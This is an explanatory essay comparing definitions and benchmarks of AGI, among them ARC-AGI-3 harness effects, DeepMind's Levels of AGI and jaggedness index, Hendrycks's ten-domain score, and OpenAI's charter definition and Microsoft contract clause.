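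The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, the median for people who finished the same level. It squares the ratio of the baseline to the system's count, so a system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking does not lower the score. Counting actions directly measures how much experience a system needs, which none of the grid puzzles could do. At launch, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

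### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 hidden games with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7% and cost about $26,000. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. In a run with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

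The harness made such a difference because Astra does much of its reasoning in hidden text before it replies, and each move in a game is a separate request. The standard harness discards the hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes in the model's visible reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, includes the hidden reasoning in the next request and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

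Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this explanation. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It did worst at the "low" setting and better, at 35.2%, with reasoning turned off, perhaps because it then did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

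OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol completed all six once OpenAI turned on the two settings. Chollet replied, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness is not allowed if someone made it for the test or put knowledge of the test's format into it, but that general settings every customer can use are fair.

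The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. The harness does matter, but this one contains no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize had earlier seen a harness that did contain such help, which researchers had built around three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's average to almost 100% over 55 games that OpenAI had not seen. Human players also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

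Other models have since produced similar gaps. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that accompanied the contest results on December 4.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
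| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

In the offline contests, Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### What a saturated test proves

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. So although ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The baseline for each level counts only people who finished it, which makes the comparison with people stricter than it may sound. Astra therefore did better than the median successful player on nearly every level.

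But the score covers only part of Chollet's formula. It measures the experience a system needs inside a game and leaves out priors, and in 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Astra had been trained on a large part of what people have written before it saw its first game. Much of that knowledge may not count against it, because his formula hardly penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, and ARC Prize tried to make every game unlike existing ones. How much it counts depends on how much relevant practice Astra's training included, which outsiders cannot judge. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

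ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model built explicit symbolic descriptions of how each game worked, an approach he had urged for years, but he thought it was unclear how robust this ability was and expected many failures on open-ended tasks. The AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

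People who think AGI has arrived can reply that the critics keep changing their standard. This is an old complaint. The historian Pamela McCorduck described critics who responded to each new feat, such as playing good checkers, with "that's not thinking". Chollet answered in 2019 that critics who demand the ability to learn, and accept no particular skill in its place, have kept the same standard.

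That answer works for chess but not for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize built as a test of learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen, and Astra has now done so. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027, aimed at what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

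In its defence, ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which the foundation describes as a moving target by definition. A test built to expose one gap is no longer useful for that purpose once the gap closes, so it is fair to follow it with a test of something else.

This seems right for ARC-AGI-3, but it means that each test can show only whether a system lacks a particular ability, not whether it lacks others. The series could support a claim that AGI had arrived only if ARC Prize said in advance what would end the series. One natural end would be when designers could no longer find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. ARC-AGI-4 may not fit that pattern, because inventing new ideas is hard for most people too. If ordinary testers cannot do the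 new tasks, ARC Prize will find it harder to answer the charge of moving the goalposts.

### The research this target favours

Chollet expected his definition to draw researchers towards program synthesis, in which a system writes a program that fits a few examples. He suggested creating a special programming language with core knowledge built in, then searching for short programs that turn each input grid into its output grid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried a similar approach without a neural network. Their program scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 per puzzle.

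The most successful systems combine the two approaches by having language models write the programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the contests' public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several copies of a model write and test programs independently, and another step revises their answers. For the games, each agent tests a hypothesis with a few actions, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Frieder credits the scores to many complementary choices, including ways to fit a large model on limited hardware. Astra worked similarly when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate trial. It wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols.

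The definition also favours learning from very little data, and the tests are still somewhat useful for measuring that. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small model from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. Vakde considers even ARC-AGI-1 unsaturated if one excludes large language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles. Those systems have the most priors and experience, so a comparison without them is closer to Chollet's formula than the official leaderboard is.

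## Two definitions that score AI against human abilities

The ARC-AGI tests concentrate on learning and reasoning, while two definitions of AGI try to cover all human cognitive abilities by comparing machines with people on each one. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks a system by the share of skilled adults it can outperform. The other, by Dan Hendrycks of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, scores a system out of 100 across ten areas of human cognition.

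### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier formulations, including the Turing test and OpenAI's definition, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. It should consider both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not require physical tasks. It should require only that a system could do the work, since legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use. The tasks should be ones people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than ordinary benchmarks. Finally, the definition should mark stages along the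 way, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

In this definition, learning is one of many required skills, whereas Chollet considers it the core of intelligence. The definition's grid has six levels of performance and two of generality.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
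| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

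A system earns a level in the general column by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits many earlier definitions of AGI, while OpenAI's definition is closer to "Virtuoso AGI". They call a general system at the top level a superintelligence. It must outperform every individual human, while Genewein and colleagues' later definition requires outperforming large groups of experts.

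The chess program Stockfish is easy to place because it is superhuman at chess and does nothing else. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated it an Emerging AGI. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report that the systems of about 2024 were still at that level.

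A 2026 model such as GPT-6 Astra is harder to place. It beat the median successful player on ARC-AGI-3, which is at least competent performance on that task. But Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks to test or set the exact share a system must pass. They expected that share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They also left open whether certain tasks, such as learning new skills, are mandatory. Two evaluators could therefore agree that Astra matches the median skilled adult on 80% of some list of tasks and still disagree about whether it is a Competent AGI.

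Choosing the comparison group also takes some judgement. Morris and colleagues would measure a system's English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. For chess, the skilled adults could be everyone who knows the rules or only people who play in tournaments, and a program in the middle of the first group would lose to most of the second. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, although their grid calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

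According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. A system competent at 20% of tasks and one competent at 70% could both be Emerging AGIs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, with six levels that describe the role people give a system: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A translation app is a tool, a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, and an agent works entirely on its own. Greater ability makes the higher levels practical, but people can still choose to use a very capable system as a tool. Each step up introduces new risks, from loss of skill when people rely on tools to misaligned goals and concentrated power when they rely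 on agents. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires an AGI to be autonomous.

### DeepMind's follow-up work on uneven abilities

A single AGI level shows little about how uneven a system's abilities are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to measure this unevenness. It treats a system's AGI level as a floor of general ability, with possible spikes above it in individual skills.

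Their method starts with a set of tasks and people's scores on them. For each task, an evaluator subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The result, called a z-score, is 0 for a model at the human average and 1 for one that is one standard deviation above it. The evaluator caps z-scores at 3 in either direction so that one vastly superhuman skill does not dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores. An index of 0 means the model has the same z-score on every task, even if that score is far below the human average.

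Morris and colleagues illustrate this with the AIME mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Contestants averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and people averaged 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME score | AIME z-score | Puzzle score | Puzzle z-score | Mean z-score | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
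| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better and less jagged, although two tasks are far too few to characterise it. The scores also depend heavily on the comparison group. AIME contestants are unusually good at mathematics, while the people who tried the puzzles were not experts. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 3 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, raising its jaggedness from 0.91 to about 1.3.

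Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven abilities will tend to complement human workers, who can fill its gaps, and that one with more even abilities may replace them quickly once it is cheap enough. They also suspect that dangerous spikes in ability become more likely as a system's weakest abilities improve, and note that planning something like a biological attack takes several skills at once. They leave testing these hypotheses to future research. If the hypotheses are right, an uneven system could transform parts of society before it qualified as AGI.

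*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) supplies the list of abilities that the 2023 paper lacked. Morris and Legg co-wrote both papers. The 2026 paper lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Evaluators would test a system on several private tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people it outperforms. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

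Burnell and colleagues have not scored any real system this way, because much of the list lacks good tests, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post by Burnell and Kelly (2026), Google announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

The human sample has changed too. The 2023 definition compared AI with adults who had the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Most of these adults cannot program, so a model could write better code than 95% of them and still be worse than the median programmer. A system could therefore score above the median on all ten faculties without being a Competent AGI in the 2023 sense.

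### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has proposed a much harder test. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and would assess it with an "Einstein Test". The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026), describes this as testing whether a system with only the knowledge Einstein had in 1911 could come up with general relativity, his theory of gravity, as he did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the system's knowledge ends in 1901 and it has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity.

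Zahavy (2026), one of Hassabis's researchers, doubts that today's language models could pass. *LLMs can't jump* distinguishes abduction, which invents a new explanation, from deduction, which works out the consequences of known premises, and induction, which finds patterns in data. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductive part of Einstein's work if given his assumptions, but that it has no mechanism for inventing them, and that there was too little data at the time for anyone to find them by induction. Lerchner's suspected "abstraction barrier" is a similar idea. Zahavy suggests a remedy of world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change.

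If Zahavy is right that a model could not invent the key assumptions, the 1901 version is the better test. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, so a model trained on the science of 1911 would start with one of those assumptions.

Either version is hard to run fairly. 金融界 reports that an independent researcher, Michael Hla, has trained a model called GPT-1900 to try to rediscover light quanta and both theories of relativity. Far less text survives from before 1900 than companies use to train a modern model, so such a model might fail only because it had too little data. It might also succeed only because its training text included a later edition with a modern preface, or because the researcher, who knows the answer, asked leading questions.

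The test also fits Hassabis's own definition poorly. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so a system with human-level cognition could fail too. A system that passed would be extraordinarily good at theoretical physics, but might still be unable to remember last week's conversation. The test is more useful as a measure of originality, which ARC Prize hopes to examine in ARC-AGI-4.

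### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results.

The theory rests on correlations between test scores. People who do well on one test tend to do fairly well on others, and scores on some tests are especially closely related. A statistical technique called factor analysis turns these patterns into a hierarchy, with a general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities and explains that Hendrycks and colleagues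 dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, split among narrower abilities. Graders give the system tasks based on tests for people, and it gets no extra credit for superhuman performance.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
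| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The tasks for memory storage include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the plot of a film that the user showed the system the previous weekend. Both models scored zero. Retrieval concerns what a model already knows. Both models could produce ideas quickly but lost all four points for accuracy, because they often made things up. One sample question is about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. Both models read and write fast, but they scored low on speed because the domain also includes reaction times and moving a mouse pointer, and GPT-5 was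 slow at tasks that involved images or sound.

GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI. It lost 22 of those points in the three memory domains and three in reasoning, so a perfect reasoning score would have raised its total only to 60%. Reasoning, the ability ARC Prize has spent years measuring, accounts for a tenth of the score, so Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 would count for little under this definition.

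Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. As of August 2026, their website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2025, also relied on their published figures. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but graders may differ in strictness.

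A score of 100% is also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of every area tested. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean more than a college degree, and presumably many graduates would fall short in music, geometry or mental rotation. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

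### What the average hides

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage would average 90%, which looks close to AGI, yet it would forget everything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score in each domain alongside the total.

A geometric mean treats the system very differently. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

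$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90 \qquad\qquad \sqrt[10]{100^9 \times 0} = 0$$

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that an ordinary average wrongly lets strength in one make up for failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes both of these:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \cdots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

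Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the domain scores, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Negative values of $p$ penalize weak domains even more. Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over every $p$ from −1 to 1.

| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Final score |
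|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure. One of GPT-5's scores is 0, which would make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score and gets 16%. With a thousandth instead, the geometric mean would be about 31% and the final score about 29%. Fourati also notes that the final score of 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

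A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on how abilities are divided into domains. The list of 16 human abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, and no domain would have been at zero. The ordinary average of the nine domains would have changed little, to 61%, but the geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 54%. Separating storage from retrieval makes sense because a model can recall what it learned in training and still store nothing new. But the same reasoning applies inside the other domains. When Fourati takes geometric means within them, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero, because it showed no ability in rhythm or musical judgement.

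Strict averages therefore exaggerate small gaps when abilities are divided finely enough, while an ordinary average can hide a crippling gap. Fourati is right that 57% overstates how close GPT-5 was to doing everything an educated adult can, but 24% is not a more natural measure. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

### Whether human tests and borrowed memory count

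Psychologists can estimate a broad ability with a short test because people's scores on it correlate with many other things. Those correlations may not hold for machines. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory for text and zero for reasoning, which would be very strange in a person because the two abilities are closely related in humans. A test of holding a list of digits in mind can measure a mental limit in people but almost nothing in a language model, because the model has the digits in its input.

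*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that the odd profiles arise because AI systems improve most where training data and tests are plentiful and stall where they are scarce. A high score may then show that a model has practised similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions to guard against this, and Burnell and colleagues want private tests in several formats. These precautions would catch memorised answers but would not show that a high score predicts the same things about a model as about a person. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. LeCun and the other proponents of superhuman adaptable intelligence go further and reject human ability as the standard.

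The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory existed before anyone wanted to use it to decide whether a machine was an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition for this, because the definition's proponents cannot redraw the list of abilities to suit a result. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped build the theory, however. The paper also lists choices that remain open, including the weights, the way to combine the scores, and the conditions for testing memory.

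The conditions for memory are important because developers can compensate for its absence. They can give a model a very long context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, or let it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A long context takes a lot of computing power and fails when a job involves weeks of accumulated information, while document search lets a model retrieve facts without learning from experience. The researchers suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

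Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest of the system. They acknowledge that if a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would at least give the people in the comparison the same tools.

*A Definition of AGI* does not make clear in its tasks whether saved notes count as memory. A system that saved a grocery list to a file and read it the next day could recall the list, and the task gives a grader no reason to mark the answer wrong. Yet the paper's discussion of contortions suggests that this isn't real memory. Whether such aids are allowed can change a score greatly, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

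It seems reasonable to count notes that a system makes and uses by itself as memory, since people rely on notes too, and an employer would care only that the list was right. But notes preserve facts better than they preserve skill. A person who has done a job for a month has usually become faster and better at it in ways that are hard to write down, so a grader who allows notes should also test whether the system has improved after weeks of practice.

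## OpenAI's economic definition and its 2026 claim that AGI had arrived

OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company thought Astra probably marked the beginning of AGI as the charter defines it.

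The wording matters because OpenAI made promises that depend on it. The charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on whether AGI existed.

### What the charter's words require

The charter gives no threshold for "highly autonomous". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return by operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that in Codex, the company's coding tool, the model makes its own assumptions about routine points if the user doesn't reply, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. Whether this counts as highly autonomous depends on whether the phrase describes what a system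 could do alone or how people let it work. OpenAI needs the first reading because Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that human oversight and control must last forever. If AGI had to work without them, OpenAI could not build it and keep that commitment.

OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural and does not require any one of them to be general. Ten thousand specialised programs, each better than people at a single job, could together outperform humans at most work. A large enough version of MIRI's hypothetical "Kludge AI", a bundle of narrow programs that MIRI refused to call generally intelligent, could therefore meet the definition.

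"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, but did it faster, so it equals him on quality and beats him only on speed. Time spent supervising also has to count. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. The charter also leaves open which humans a system must outperform. Morris and colleagues took the standard to be close to their "Virtuoso" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but a comparison with typical workers would be far easier to pass.

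"Economically valuable work" includes manual labour, which most other current definitions leave out. It seems to exclude unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a toddler, although the same care counts when a nursery provides it. It also includes jobs in which customers want a person, so a machine that played the piano flawlessly at a wedding might still not provide what the couple were paying for.

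OpenAI has a second definition of AGI, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. If most paid work were physical, a system with no body could be smarter than people and still be unable to do most of it. The ten thousand specialised programs could do most paid work without any of them being smart.

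### How falling prices change the answer

OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work," and the obvious unit for measuring "most" is money. But the value of work depends partly on how scarce the ability to do it is, and AI makes that ability less scarce.

Suppose all the work in an economy is worth 100 units, and AI outperforms people at work worth 60. The definition is met. Competition among AI companies then cuts the price of that work by 90%, while people buy the same amount of it as before. It is now worth 6 units, the rest is still worth 40, and the AI's share has fallen from 60% to 13%:

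$$\frac{60 \times 0.1}{60 \times 0.1 + 40} = \frac{6}{46} \approx 13\%$$

The AI is as capable as before, but it no longer outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Any fall of more than a third, not just one of 90%, would have this result, because the 60 units would drop below 40 and no longer be the majority.

The answer could change repeatedly even if the AI never got worse. If it then mastered half of the remaining 40 units, it would outperform humans at work worth 26 of 46 units, or 57%, and would qualify again. Once the price of the newly mastered work also fell by 90%, the AI's share would drop to 8 of 28 units, or 29%, and it would no longer qualify.

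Lower prices can also lead people to buy more. If they bought ten times as much of the cheaper work, they would spend 60 units on it as before, and the AI would keep its majority. But whether a system is AGI would then depend on how customers respond to prices, which is not a property of the system.

One way to fix the definition is to value all work at the prices of a fixed year, as economists do when they adjust output for inflation. Genewein and colleagues similarly limited the experts in their thought experiment to 2010 technology. If the year were 2018, when OpenAI wrote the charter, a later fall in prices would not change how much the work counted. Someone would still have to choose the year, and jobs that did not exist then would not count. Measuring work in hours instead of money would also require a fixed year, because people stop spending hours on work that machines do more cheaply.

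### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI introduced its own measure, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital, drawn from nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied finished examples. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's, without knowing which was which.

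OpenAI usually reports how often a model's work was as good as or better than a professional's. At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. These figures include ties, but the charter requires AI to outperform people. If 40 points of an 83% score were ties, the model would have beaten the professional in only 43% of comparisons.

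The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a very different result. Its 240 real freelance projects, in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, took people about 29 hours on average. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to what the freelancer had delivered. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

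So within about a month, AI scored close to parity with professionals on one test and near zero on another. The second test's projects were longer than GDPval's tasks and often required video, audio or three-dimensional models, and a client could reject the whole job because of one bad part. If an agent does each part of a ten-part project acceptably 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, all ten parts will be acceptable only 11% of the time. GDPval also gave the model a clear brief and the necessary files, whereas in most jobs working out what the client wants is part of the work. The 2.5% figure predates Astra by about ten months, so it is weak evidence of what Astra can do.

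For Astra, OpenAI published results on two other tests of practical work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 48.7% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 17.4% |

The rise on AutomationBench is large, but without human scores, neither result shows whether Astra outperforms people. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The launch results do not include GDPval.

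Even a perfect score on all these tests might not meet the charter's definition, because they cover only work done on a computer. If such work made up 40% of the value of all work, an AI that did all of it better than people would still not outperform them at "most" work.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI said on its website that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and from then on Microsoft would have no right to the new systems. The clause was meant to keep a commercial investor from controlling AGI, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

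In 2024 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a rival, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed to define AGI by a financial test: OpenAI would have to build systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could receive. This test is much easier to check than the wording of OpenAI's charter, but it measures profit rather than general ability. A highly capable system would fail if OpenAI sold it at cost, and a narrow system that only chose advertisements might pass if it made enough money.

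The companies changed the clause on October 28, 2025. Their joint announcement said an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

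The panel soon lost its role. In April 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

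In early 2026, the same declaration would have gone to the experts, who would have had to agree on a standard and apply it. By the time Brockman spoke, declaring AGI had no contractual consequences for OpenAI, and nobody was responsible for checking the claim. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and finds OpenAI's use of it flippant.

### Astra and the claims of September 2026

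Brockman hedged his claim. He told reporters that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left them to decide whether Astra qualified. In the Stratechery interview, before the release, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This prediction is about people's opinions, so it could come true even if no system met the charter's definition.

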